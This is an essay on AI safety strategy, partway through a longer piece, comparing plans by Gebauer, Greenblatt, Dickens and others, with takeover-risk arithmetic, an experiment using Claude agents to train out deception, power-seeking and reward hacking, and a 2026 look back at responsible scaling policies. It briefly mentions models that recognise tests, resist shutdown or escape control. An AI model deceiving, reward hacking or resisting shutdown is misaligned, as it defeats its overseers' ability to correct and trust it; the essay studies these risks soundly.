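|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000–75,000 | $15,000–25,000 | $10,000–14,000 | 150 hours |
| About $100,000 | $30,000–50,000 | $20,000–30,000 | 225–375 hours |
| About $250,000 | $60,000–100,000 | $40,000–50,000 | 225–375 hours |

The largest budget would also have paid for a retreat at which the winners could refine their proposals, and $30,000–50,000 of publicity.

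The contest probably never took place. Gebauer planned to close submissions in late October and announce the winners about a month later, but nobody appears to have announced any. In March 2026 the contest was still the only project on Gebauer's Manifund profile, which showed a balance of zero. The zero balance is weak evidence by itself, because he could have received a grant and spent it. His proposal got 18 points and no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, so funders may have overlooked the idea rather than rejected it.

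### Seth Herd's defence of planning

Seth Herd, one of the contest's two advisers, published a defence of planning that July and urged people to fund Gebauer. He had spent a couple of decades in cognitive neuroscience, where he was amazed by how little anybody planned for the field as a whole. Researchers followed local incentives, and nobody was responsible for working out what the field needed to do to reach a goal by a certain date. Herd thought slow progress and many mistakes were acceptable in most sciences but not in alignment. He also expected alignment to eventually become an engineering effort, and engineers rely on careful plans.

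Herd thought the field's default plan was to study current AI systems, buy time through governance and control, and make a real plan once researchers could see what kind of AGI they had to align. This is close to Vaintrob's advice to fill in the map before choosing a route. Herd considered the default plan perfectly reasonable unless timelines were short, in which case somebody should already have written the real plan. He thought people could see enough of what AGI would look like to write it.

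The replies to Hobbhahn's post had persuaded him that the existing plans were inadequate. He found fairly complete plans for control and interpretability, but he thought these could only assist alignment or serve as a fallback if it failed. He also suspected that people avoided the subject because it was painful. He had heard serious researchers say that if timelines are short "we just die", and he thought they had concluded this without looking for ways to avoid that outcome.

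Others were more hopeful, because current language models seem fairly well aligned and the first AGI might closely resemble them. Herd called this a forlorn hope, but he still wanted someone to enter a plan based on it in the contest. He expected that writing out the full argument would show it was wrong, though he would have been glad if it turned out to be right. By his standards, then, even a losing entry could be worth the judges' time.

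Herd knew of the objection that planning wastes the time of the most valuable researchers. He replied briefly that good planning requires a real understanding of the technical challenges. This is better read as a claim that researchers who plan have to think hard about technical questions and learn something about them, so the time is not lost to research, than as a claim that only top researchers can plan well. The second claim would concede that planning takes up a lot of these researchers' time, and Herd would still have to show that it is worth it.

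Herd's own work is some evidence for the better reading. He had once hoped that as AI agents got better at reasoning, they would adopt goals consistent with their past habits. He came to think this unlikely, and concluded that the good behaviour of language models so far was almost no evidence that they would keep the intended goals once they could reason about them. Right or wrong, that conclusion is about AI systems and not just about strategy. But he reached it after about two years of thinking about how current approaches might lead to AGI, so it is little evidence of what an expert would learn from drafting a contest entry over a weekend.

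### One plan for everybody

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more than a contest, and proposed that the whole field agree on one high-level plan, keep it in one prominent place, and update it as better ideas came along. He had come to AI safety from business strategy and was surprised that about 30 people he spoke to at a conference had no shared idea of the overall plan.

His test for any project was whether its complete success would make AI safe. If Redwood Research found a way to control even a misaligned superintelligence, for example, somebody would still have to make every developer use it. He thought the field had neglected this enforcement problem. He compared a researcher without a plan to a craftsman who spends months carving a door for a community centre, then learns that the building has no walls.

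Under his rules, even a flawed plan would stay in place as the best available until a critic offered a better one. He thought its flaws would attract people and money to the parts that needed work. In a draft he said he had hastily thrown together, he proposed solving misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents, then enforcing the solutions worldwide. He suggested aiming for a risk of extinction from AI of 1 in 14 million per century, roughly the chance that a single airline flight ends in a fatal crash.

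He took seriously the objection that a single plan could steer everybody in the wrong direction and deprive an unintuitive idea that would have worked of resources. He replied that the plan could set aside resources for alternatives, and that if people thought it best to try many things at once, that could be the plan. This answers the objection only by giving up much of what he wanted, because a plan to try many things can't show researchers that their work isn't needed.

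There is also some evidence that people would not do the work. A website called AI-Plans already let people post plans and vote on them, and a reader who checked it found only one with a score above zero. The reader took this as a sign that the community is good at criticism and bad at offering replacements. Upkeep would also take a lot of time. Under the proposal, groups of specialists would debate each part of the plan, and smaller groups below them would settle the details. If 20 specialists spent two hours a week on this, it would take more than 2,000 hours a year for as long as the plan existed.

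### What the contest would have cost in hours

A contest takes a limited amount of time. Gebauer estimated that three reviewers, each spending half an hour on each of 100 entries, would need 150 hours for a first reading to produce a shortlist. His smallest budget has no separate item for the closer reading of the shortlist. Five reviewers spending 45 minutes per entry would need 375 hours, or more than nine 40-hour weeks. With 135 entries, the number Open Philanthropy's contest drew, they would need about 506 hours.

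Reviewing would still have taken only a small part of the total time. If each entrant spent five to ten hours writing, which is not much for an expert writing down views they already hold, 100 entries would take 500 to 1,000 hours. If each entrant spent over 100 hours preparing, as Jones had, the total would exceed 10,000 hours. Gebauer also budgeted for an organiser to work 15 hours a week for 26 weeks, or 390 hours, though that person need not be an alignment researcher.

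With ten hours per entry and the more thorough review, the contest would take about 1,765 hours, which is most of a working year for one person. That seems small for a field with hundreds of researchers, but the hours are worth more if they come from the best ones, and the prizes alone were too small to attract those people. Spread over 100 entries, the smallest prize fund comes to between $150 and $250 per entry, or $15 to $25 an hour, and the largest comes to no more than $100 an hour. Senior researchers would need other reasons to enter, while newcomers with more free time would find the contest more attractive. Gebauer knew that earlier contests had relied too much on inexperienced people.

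To be worth those hours, the contest would have to change what somebody does. It would roughly make up for them if it moved one researcher from a year of useless work to a year of useful work, or if it made a team of ten about 10 per cent more effective for a year. Both are modest effects, but it is easy to imagine a contest that has neither, in which 100 people write plans, a few judges enjoy the best ones, and everybody goes back to what they were doing before.

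Gebauer budgeted for publicity but named no company or funder that had agreed to respond to the winning plan. A better design would start from a decision that somebody has to make. For example, a funder could say which grants it was unsure about and what would change its mind, and entrants could argue about those. Judges could also write down their priorities before and after reading the entries. This would take each judge about an hour and would show who changed their mind and about what, which is evidence that nearly every other planning project lacks.

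### Researchers at $4 an hour

How much is lost when a researcher spends an hour planning also depends on what they would otherwise have done with that hour, and by 2026 AI systems could do some of that work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had described an earlier experiment on using Claude for alignment research.

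Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of failure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards
- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
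- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, a group of AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each training method an agent proposed, it wrote a short paper before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read and build on one another's results, but they could not train on test data or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

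A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 40 to 70 per cent would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests so that a method got zero overall if it failed to improve the model's result on even one. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

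The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case, their top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Anthropic paid them $150 an hour for up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the computers they used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person working the full eight hours.

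But the people had a serious handicap because they could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and Chen and colleagues reported the best. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and people closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's method was only 20 per cent better than the best of those proposals. Chen and colleagues did not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they acknowledged that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

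Another result is more relevant to planning. The researchers started 30 runs from an idea written by one of the human experts and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. An expert's opinion about where to start seems not to have helped, at least on problems like these, where agents can read the literature and quickly find out what works.

But people had already made the larger choices of which ten failures to study and which tests would count as measuring them. Chen and colleagues pointed out that some failures are so new or rare that no test exists for them, which leaves agents without a score to improve. They also worried that dangerous behaviour might appear only when an AI works for days at a time, which would make each experiment too slow for agents to try hundreds of ideas. In their plans, Hobbhahn and DeepMind were trying to decide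 which of these failures to worry about and how to measure them.

### Who should plan when AI does the experiments

OpenAI's researchers were also handing over much of their work to AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had built a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every day of human work, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this ratio shows how much work researchers delegate, not how many of them the agents could replace.

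OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to release or pause a system. It also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction. This is limited evidence that the agents did little planning, because the company measured output by the amount of text. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction even if agents did a lot of it. OpenAI's statement about who sets priorities is clearer evidence, though it is the company's own account of itself.

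This is arguably a reason for people to plan more. If an agent can run an experiment for a few dollars, a researcher gives up less by spending an afternoon on strategy. The strategy is also worth more, because many agents will act on it. OpenAI expected its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and choosing what to work on appears to be one of those tasks. METR's finding that models could not yet design useful new evaluations supports this.

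But the agents still need supervision. Somebody had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If a researcher's attention keeps three agents working well, an hour spent on a plan may take away an hour of the researcher's work and some of the agents' work. So automation could increase the work lost to planning for a while, until agents need less help. At $150 an hour, the 375 hours of reviewing for Gebauer's contest would cost $56,250, three times what they would cost at his rate of $50.

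People could also hand the planning to AI. The experiment with human-written ideas suggests that agents can already set their own direction when the goal is clear, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. An agent could read all 50 of the plans Jones collected in minutes, look for contradictions, and write a new version whenever an assumption failed. People who write plans have mostly neglected to update them this way, and updating is probably the easiest of these tasks to automate.

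It is harder to judge whether a plan is good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when research is hard for people to check, its results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI system sabotages the work. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures they could test for, but nobody has a test for whether a plan will get the world safely through the arrival of AGI.

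This means AI would make entries to a contest like Gebauer's easier to write but no quicker to judge. Three reviewers who each spent half an hour on each of 1,000 machine-written plans would need 1,500 hours in total. They could have AI do the reading too, but only if they trusted it to catch the mistakes they would have missed themselves.

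## Plans for several possible futures: Greenblatt and Dickens

Hobbhahn assumed that no major treaty would come in time, and DeepMind assumed that AI capabilities would not jump suddenly. A planner who is unsure about such things can instead prepare for several futures and estimate how likely each one is. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Hobbhahn had thanked for comments, did this in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He sorted futures by political will, meaning roughly how much governments and companies would give up to prevent an AI takeover.

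### A plan for each level of political will

More political will gives a careful developer more lead time, meaning time to work on safety before somebody less careful overtakes it. Plan A requires strong international cooperation. Countries would invest heavily in safety for ten years while letting AI capabilities grow slowly and under control. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.

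Plan C does not depend on government involvement. The leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months over competitors to work on preventing misalignment. It aims to hand off quickly to AI systems, and Greenblatt expected that the handoff might be "janky", or clumsily put together. In Plan D, even the company is mostly uninterested. A small team inside it tries, with limited computing power, to get useful safety research out of the AI and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In the fifth case, E, almost nobody is working on the problem, so the main job is to create some political will.

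The plans therefore differ in who could carry them out. Plans A and B are for governments, Plan C is for a company's leaders, and Plan D is for a few employees. Hobbhahn's imaginary company, which would accept a delay of up to three months, belongs near the short end of Plan C's range of delays. If Google's leaders overruled their safety team, the team would be in a situation like the one Plan D describes.

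*Ten people on the inside* describes two ways a situation like Plan D could arise. A company that is careless about misalignment could have a clear lead, or many companies could deploy powerful AI at the same time, and some would very likely be careless. Ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could still reduce the risk substantially. But if there are many companies, the ten have to be at the right one, so every major developer needs some employees like this.

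### What the numbers can rank

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent in case E. To calculate the overall risk, one multiplies the risk in each case by the probability of that case and adds the results. The table does this using Greenblatt's lead times and his two risk figures. All the other percentages are illustrative, not his estimates.

| Case | What is available for safety work | Takeover risk | Probability (illustrative) | Contribution to overall risk |
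|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years, through international cooperation | 7% | 10% | 0.7 points |
| B | 1–3 years, secured by the US government | 15% (illustrative) | 10% | 1.5 points |
| C | 2–9 months, from the leading company's own lead | 30% (illustrative) | 20% | 6.0 points |
| D | A small team with limited computing power | 50% (illustrative) | 40% | 20.0 points |
| E | Almost nothing | 75% | 20% | 15.0 points |
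| Overall | | | 100% | 43.2% |

People can lower the overall risk by making a better case more likely. Moving ten percentage points of probability from E to A lowers it by 6.8 points, because those ten points now carry a 7 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent. Moving ten points from D to C lowers it by only 2.

They can also make one of the cases safer. Cutting the risk in D from 50 to 45 per cent lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points. The same five-point cut lowers it by 1 point in C and half a point in A, because those cases are less likely. A technique that cut the risk by five points in B, C and D would lower the overall risk by 3.5 points, so it helps if a technique works no matter who ends up in charge.

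Even a table this rough can help people set priorities. In the example, D and E account for about four-fifths of the overall risk. Greenblatt did the same exercise with his own probabilities and risks, and concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Case E is dangerous too, but a better safety technique does little good at a company where almost nobody would use it, so somebody first has to improve the situation to D or better.

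Greenblatt's own two figures are enough to imply that making Plan A perfectly safe would lower the overall risk by about as much as making it a tenth more likely (from 10 to 11 per cent, for example) at the expense of Plan E. So work on Plan A is useful mostly if it makes governments more willing to adopt such a plan.

The order of the other cases depends more on guesses. Suppose an optimist about politics gives A, B and C a 25 per cent chance each, D 15 per cent and E 10 per cent. If the risk within each case stays the same, the overall risk falls to 28 per cent, and a five-point cut in risk does more good in A, B or C than in D. A pessimist who gives E 50 per cent, D 35, C 10, B 3 and A 2 gets an overall risk of about 59 per cent, nearly two-thirds of it from E. The optimist might go into diplomacy, and the pessimist start by persuading company leaders to take the problem seriously.

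The table also leaves out how much effort each change takes. Suppose a team could spend a year lowering the risk in D by one point, which in the original example lowers the overall risk by 0.4 points. If the team spent the year campaigning instead, it would have to move about 0.6 points of probability from E to A to do equally well. With the optimist's probabilities it would have to move about 0.2 points, and with the pessimist's about 0.5. These thresholds differ by less than a factor of three, although the two people disagree strongly about politics. Estimates of what a year of research or campaigning would achieve could easily differ by a factor of ten, so they probably matter more to the choice than the probabilities in the table.

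The 6.8-point figure may also be too high, because it assumes that a world pushed into Plan A by campaigners would be as safe as one in which governments had wanted to cooperate anyway. A reluctant agreement might collapse after two years and leave the world with something more like Plan B. But in the example, moving ten points from E to B would still lower the overall risk by 6 points, so getting out of E matters much more than how far up the table the world gets.

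People don't usually choose their work by this sort of calculation. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, which compares working for an international slowdown with working on safety directly, attributes much of the choice to how hard people think the problem is. People also tend to know others who share their views, so opinions cluster. The two kinds of work are compatible, though, because a slowdown makes the better cases more likely and safety research reduces the risk in whichever case occurs.

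### Planning for 2027 or 2035

The probability of each of Greenblatt's cases depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In its 2027 scenario, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research and there are no binding international agreements on the most powerful AI. Those conditions make Plans A and B unlikely, so a planner who expects short timelines should put most of the probability on C, D and E.

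Hobbhahn had argued that a 10 per cent chance of short timelines was enough reason to want a plan. People usually also argue that short timelines deserve priority because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of takeover is higher. Forethought used the term "leverage" for how much good a person could do in a given scenario, and considered it separately from how likely the scenario was.

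The team pointed out that longer timelines give people working on AI safety more time to raise money, hire staff and understand the problem. Preventing a takeover may also be worth more if society has had time to prepare for other dangers, such as a few people using AI to seize power. But China would be more likely to lead on longer timelines, which the team expected to make an extreme concentration of power more likely.

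Two members of the team separately estimated how good the future would be on each timeline if there were no takeover. One gave a future beginning in 2027 a score of 0.21 and one beginning in 2035 a score of 0.27. The other gave them 0.044 and 0.068. Their scores for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, but both rated 2035 higher, the first by 29 per cent and the second by 54. If the two dates are equally likely, a person should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could reduce the takeover risk by about 30 to 50 per cent more in that scenario. Using the 54 per cent figure, someone who could remove one percentage point of risk on a 2035 timeline would need to remove about one and a half on a 2027 timeline.

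Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately would meet this condition. It thought funders should focus on years closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with little time to start projects or train people. It also thought detailed plans for reducing risk with ready-to-use techniques were most valuable on short timelines. This supports plans like Hobbhahn's, but only if they do not depend on years of preparation. The end of 2027 was almost two years away in January 2026, and little more than one year away by late 2026.

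However, the team said that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, it could easily have rated the future highest on the shortest timeline. It trusted its general point about including the value of the future more than it trusted the numbers. Before the exercise, the team had thought the future would probably be better on longer timelines because shorter ones seemed so chaotic. It became much less sure when it worked through what a Chinese lead would mean. Few other planners have recorded a specific belief that changed because they wrote down rough numbers.

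### Several routes at once

Only one of Greenblatt's cases can happen, so the overall risk is an average across them. Michael Dickens was more interested in measures that people can pursue at the same time, so that one might work if another fails. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, he called most plans "depth-first" because they follow a single path on which every step has to work.

Dickens's example was Google's April 2025 paper, which he thought was the best plan from any leading AI company. He listed eight conditions necessary for its success and said there were many more. For example, the company's tests must reveal any dangerous abilities a model has. Google must devote enough computing power to alignment research even when other uses would be more profitable. An AI good enough to solve alignment must not already be a threat to humanity, and an AI below superintelligence must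 be able to solve it. Dickens was unsure about the last condition because people may need to make moral progress before they can specify how an AI should behave, and an unaligned AI might not be able to help with that.

Dickens was worried about long lists of conditions that each look fairly safe, because the chance that all of them hold can be low. For example, if eight independent conditions each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold about 17 per cent of the time.

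He defined a breadth-first plan as one with several measures that depend on different conditions. One measure needs only condition A, another only B, and a third only C, so the plan still works if any two conditions fail. Dickens found some of this in Google's paper, which provides for control if alignment fails. He also noticed that one of his eight conditions could be met in several ways. The AI that helps with alignment research could be aligned, its misalignment could be easy to spot, or people could supervise it so well that its alignment did not matter. He wanted more such alternatives within every part of a plan.

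In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a route with five independent conditions at 80 per cent each succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. If a second route has the same odds and entirely separate conditions, both fail together about 45 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.67), so at least one succeeds about 55 per cent of the time. To match that with a single route, planners would have to raise the chance of every condition from 80 to nearly 89 per cent.

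Dickens thought planners should concentrate on the routes with the fewest conditions. He acknowledged in a footnote that a route should really be judged by the chance that all its conditions hold. For example, a route with a single condition that has a 20 per cent chance of holding is worse than the five-condition route in the illustration.

It also affects the example Dickens liked best, a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI that considers four possible futures and how each could end well. They favoured "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then stop it. Dickens took the report to show that this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. But governments have to be willing to stop, and someone who thinks that very unlikely can accept Dickens's method and still prefer to help a small team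 inside a company.

### When routes fail together

The figure of 55 per cent is too high if the same event can block both routes. If the routes share one of their five conditions, such as the willingness of the leading company's managers to delay a product, the chance that at least one route works falls to about 52 per cent. If they share four conditions, it falls to 39 per cent. If they share all five, the second route adds nothing and the chance is again 33 per cent.

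A condition that every route shares limits the chance that any of them will succeed. If every route needs the managers to be willing, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will be, even a thousand routes can't raise the chance of success above 30 per cent. The two routes in the example would bring it to about 20 per cent. Planners in this position would do better to make the managers more likely to be willing than to invent a third route.

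*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the same problem for alignment techniques. As with Hobbhahn's monitors, much depends on whether the failures are independent. In the paper's example, ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures were perfectly correlated.

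They then checked seven techniques against seven general ways a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures. For example, developers may be unable or unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the sacrifices needed to make a system safe, which often include worse performance. Or capabilities may grow so far or so suddenly that a technique stops working. Either failure could ruin several routes in a plan at once.

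Dung and Mai's analysis was theoretical, so planners can't use it to work out how much to subtract from 55 per cent. It also left out control and testing, which might fail for different reasons. But they made the useful point that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it does not fail in the same circumstances as the others. If a planner has one route with a 33 per cent chance of success, adding an independent route with only a 10 per cent chance raises the total to about 40 per cent, while adding another 33 per cent route that always fails when the first does would not raise it at all.

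Some techniques can't be used together because they require developers to train AI differently from the start. Dung and Mai thought it could still be worth keeping one in reserve. If ordinary training produced systems that seriously resisted being shut down, developers could switch to a method less likely to do so, provided somebody had already worked on it.

One of Dickens's readers doubted that a breadth-first plan was possible. The reader argued that no plan would save anyone if an AI could become vastly superhuman during 16 hours of training, with no warning, though the evidence on how AI improves seemed to be against this. Otherwise, the reader said, people would need a chain of AI systems in which each reliably aligns a more capable successor. If that is right, nearly every route to safe superintelligence includes this chain. The chain might be long, and if each of ten successions had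 a 95 per cent chance of going well, all ten would go well only about 60 per cent of the time. A long halt is different because people could wait to start the chain until they were better prepared.

Another reader was more enthusiastic and suggested collecting cheap measures that don't interfere with one another, such as publishing many stories and essays about well-behaved AI and having developers train models on them. The reader thought this was unlikely to have a significant effect but could be very cheap, and knew of only one person who had tried it publicly, with a grant for $5,000 worth of AI-generated science fiction. Shah's example about training data showed that someone would have to check that such measures are harmless.

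### What branching costs

Planning for several futures helps when the planner knows the possibilities but not which one will happen. If two governments signed an agreement to slow AI development, Greenblatt would have to change his probabilities, but he could keep Plan A and Plan C. This kind of planning doesn't resolve Vaintrob's objection about what researchers can't yet imagine.

It is hard to know where to stop, as BlueDot's planners found. A plan that allows for three answers to each of four questions has 81 complete paths, compared with three if it covers only the first question. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends concentrating on the branches nearest the root, since those cover the most probability and further layers quickly get complicated.

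Those branches should also last longer. It will probably matter for years whether governments intervene and how far ahead the leading company is, while the best way to monitor a model may change in months. Dickens, for example, wrote his article shortly after April 2025, put off finishing it for a year, and then warned readers that he was not sure about the current state of companies' plans. His argument about how conditions combine was as good as before, but his statement that Google had the best plan might no longer have been true.

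But Dickens also wanted planners to use breadth-first plans to find the biggest holes, and many holes are in the details that change. To find out whether Google has a fallback if its tests miss a dangerous ability, a reader has to look at what Google does now. Dickens proposed that companies publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. He also wanted governments to require companies to plan for a list of scenarios, such as AI improving at different speeds. Researchers would work out what should be on the list. Companies have the up-to-date information, but a legal requirement might lead them to write plans that nobody intends to follow.

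A rough outline of several branches takes little time. Dickens drew a quick flowchart of the options, which he said was definitely not comprehensive and only "maybe" accurate. A detailed plan takes much longer. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a separate document that is also called Plan A, took most of the team's time for a year. Five plans like that would take the same team five years, and the first might be out of date before the last was finished.

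Following several routes is harder still because people have to divide their staff and money among them. In the example with two independent routes, if dividing the staff lowers the chance of each condition from 80 to 75 per cent, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 42 per cent, still better than 33 per cent for one fully staffed route. If the chance of each condition falls to 70 per cent, two routes give only a 31 per cent chance of success, and the planners would do better to stay with one.

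The differences in lead time are a reason to prepare Plans C and D first. Under Plan A, people would have ten years, so they could work out much of the technical programme after governments had agreed to it. Under Plan C, a company with a two-month lead would have almost no time to decide what evidence justifies a handoff, and under Plan D, a small team inside a careless company might have even less. This reasoning doesn't depend on the guessed probabilities, as long as those of Plans C and D are not negligible. Some parts of Plan A would also have to be prepared early, because governments need them before the ten years can begin. These include a draft agreement and a way to check that the other side is keeping it.

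## How the plans of 2024 had held up by 2026

Late 2026 was too early to judge Greenblatt's and Dickens's plans by their results. But many people in the field had spent about two years following an older plan, and in April 2026 one of them looked back at it in *Have we already lost?*, a quick, informal series on the forum LessWrong. The writer had helped propose responsible scaling policies, a kind of safety framework, and so was partly judging their own proposal. The writer's answer to the title was no, but they thought the situation looked much worse than it had in 2024.

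### A plan that people followed

As the writer understood it in mid-2024, the plan had three stages. The first was to buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise to stop if their models became too dangerous and getting governments to adopt similar red lines. A less popular option was for a careful company to get far enough ahead to spend several months on safety.

Developers would then build AI systems that could do useful research, and find ways to align or control them. These methods could be improvised, and they only had to work on models that made researchers two or three times as productive, not on superintelligence. In the last stage, people would use the AI systems' work to find technical and political solutions for superintelligence. The writer thought the field had put the least effort into this stage, and that many people hoped to "wing it".

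The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that a pause might get enough political support once the danger was clear. It also assumed that people could not solve alignment without AI's help, but could describe the problems precisely enough for AI to work on them.

According to the writer, the field largely did what the plan required. It invested heavily in Anthropic as a place to do research, try out voluntary commitments and gain some influence. It put many talented people to work testing models for dangerous abilities. It also developed alignment and control methods for current models and explored approaches, such as interpretability, that AI systems might later take much further. Far fewer people worked on Hobbhahn's plan and BlueDot's notes, so the 2024 plan is a better test of what happens when people act on a plan.

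One reader called this "the Constellation Plan", after a Berkeley research centre where many safety organisations work, and objected that it had not been the whole field's plan. The reader added that Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had put much of its effort into making sure people could pursue other plans too. The objection is hard to settle because the writer was describing a shared understanding, not a document. Someone who reconstructs a plan two years later also knows how it turned out, and may remember it as more coherent than it was.

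A plan like this can fail in four ways. The facts can change after people make it. It may bind nobody, so the people who were supposed to act do something else. People may follow it and find that it doesn't work. Or it may reassure people who would otherwise have acted, which could leave the world worse off than having no plan.

### Buying time

The first stage went worst. *Have we already lost?* concluded that promises by individual companies were unlikely to hold. Companies were originally meant to test their models, halt if they found dangerous capabilities, and carry on if the worries turned out to be overblown. Anthropic published the first such policy, and most of the companies that followed wrote looser or vaguer ones. Many of these policies did not mention withdrawing a model. The writer thought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had plausibly violated its policy already, and Anthropic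 had made its own much less strict.

The plan also faced worse political conditions. The Trump administration explicitly opposed "AI safety", reversed several measures the writer had counted as progress, and antagonised allies whose help an international agreement would need. The writer recalled seeing the early election results on 5 November 2024 and thinking the field was now playing "on hard mode".

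Planners knew in mid-2024 that there would be an election in November. They could have prepared for either result, since plans can branch, as Bensinger had said. The writer partly blamed the failure of the governance plans on personal naivety, which seems a fairer explanation than bad luck.

One reader thought the field had also made its own position worse. Some evidence had shown racial bias in leading models, and the reader argued that Anthropic would have gained a lot of credibility on the American right if it had publicly objected and fixed the problem. It could have used that credibility against industry lobbyists, and perhaps in its later dispute with the Department of War. Nobody can check this, but if the reader is right, the political facts depended partly on what the planners did.

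The less popular way of buying time had become more realistic. In 2024 people widely believed that Anthropic's models lagged behind OpenAI's and doubted that it could keep up with companies that had far more computing power. *Have we already lost?* pointed out in its third part that by April 2026 people considered Anthropic's best models competitive with OpenAI's. That made it less implausible that Anthropic might one day lead by six months or a year. This supports Dickens's advice to keep several routes open, because the field's fallback had improved while its main route was failing. However, a lead only helps if the company uses the extra time for safety work.

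The writer also saw some hope in Europe, where governments had fallen out with Washington and might now be willing to take drastic action if they became convinced of the danger. A reader asked what a European leader could do to slow Anthropic down. The reader's best suggestion was that the Netherlands could stop supplying Taiwan with chipmaking equipment, which would slow the growth of computing power but leave companies with the chips they already had.

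### Getting useful work out of AI

The second stage had gone better than some people expected. The improvised methods for aligning and controlling models had kept working as the models became more capable. Models could increasingly tell when they were being tested, but the writer still found it plausible that many test results were informative about their behaviour in real use. The chains of thought of OpenAI's models, at least, were still fairly honest and useful for monitoring. The writer based these judgements on the models of early 2026 and warned that the methods might not work on later ones.

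More ambitious research had mostly not succeeded. The writer's examples included ambitious interpretability research and attempts to build AI "scientists" that have no goals of their own. All of this work continued, but none of it had produced a very large result.

By the plan's own standards, this is less disappointing than it sounds. The field was exploring interpretability partly because AI systems might later do most of the work, so the main test is whether they can. Two years of human effort provide little evidence about that.

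The writer gave no separate verdict on the third stage. The best evidence on it is probably Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, which supports the assumption that people can hand over well-specified technical problems. But the plan also needed political solutions, such as treaties, which nobody can score after half an hour of training.

### Too much in one company

The writer estimated that in 2024 Anthropic employed less than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, though more than any other organisation. By 2026 it clearly employed more than half. The writer concluded that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

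This was not clearly a mistake. If the aim is for a careful company to win the race, that company needs good people. But it is a problem if Anthropic is wrong about an important safety question, if money or status distorts its judgement, or if it already has more talented people than it can use well.

Several readers disputed the claim. One called it an exaggeration, since many safety organisations aren't Anthropic, and thought the writer should just say that too many of them are too friendly to the company. Another suggested claiming instead that organisations not close to Anthropic have little influence on events, but thought even that was plausible only for technical research and false for work on policy, forecasting and public opinion.

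A third reader said technical research might be different, because much of the behaviour that worries researchers doesn't appear in small models, and large companies publish some of their results late or never. An outsider can spend months on a problem without access to models large enough to show the behaviour, and then learn that a company solved it a year earlier.

The readers were right that the writer overstated the point. The third part of the series itself listed the survival of government AI safety institutes and of other developers' safety teams as a reason for optimism, and many of these institutes and teams had grown. The writer also gave no figures for the share of talent, which would depend on how one measures skill.

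In the 2024 plan, Anthropic was supposed to do technical research, pioneer voluntary commitments and perhaps gain a lead that it could use for safety. These three routes all depend on the judgement of the same few managers, so one bad decision could block all of them.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards models that far off would need.

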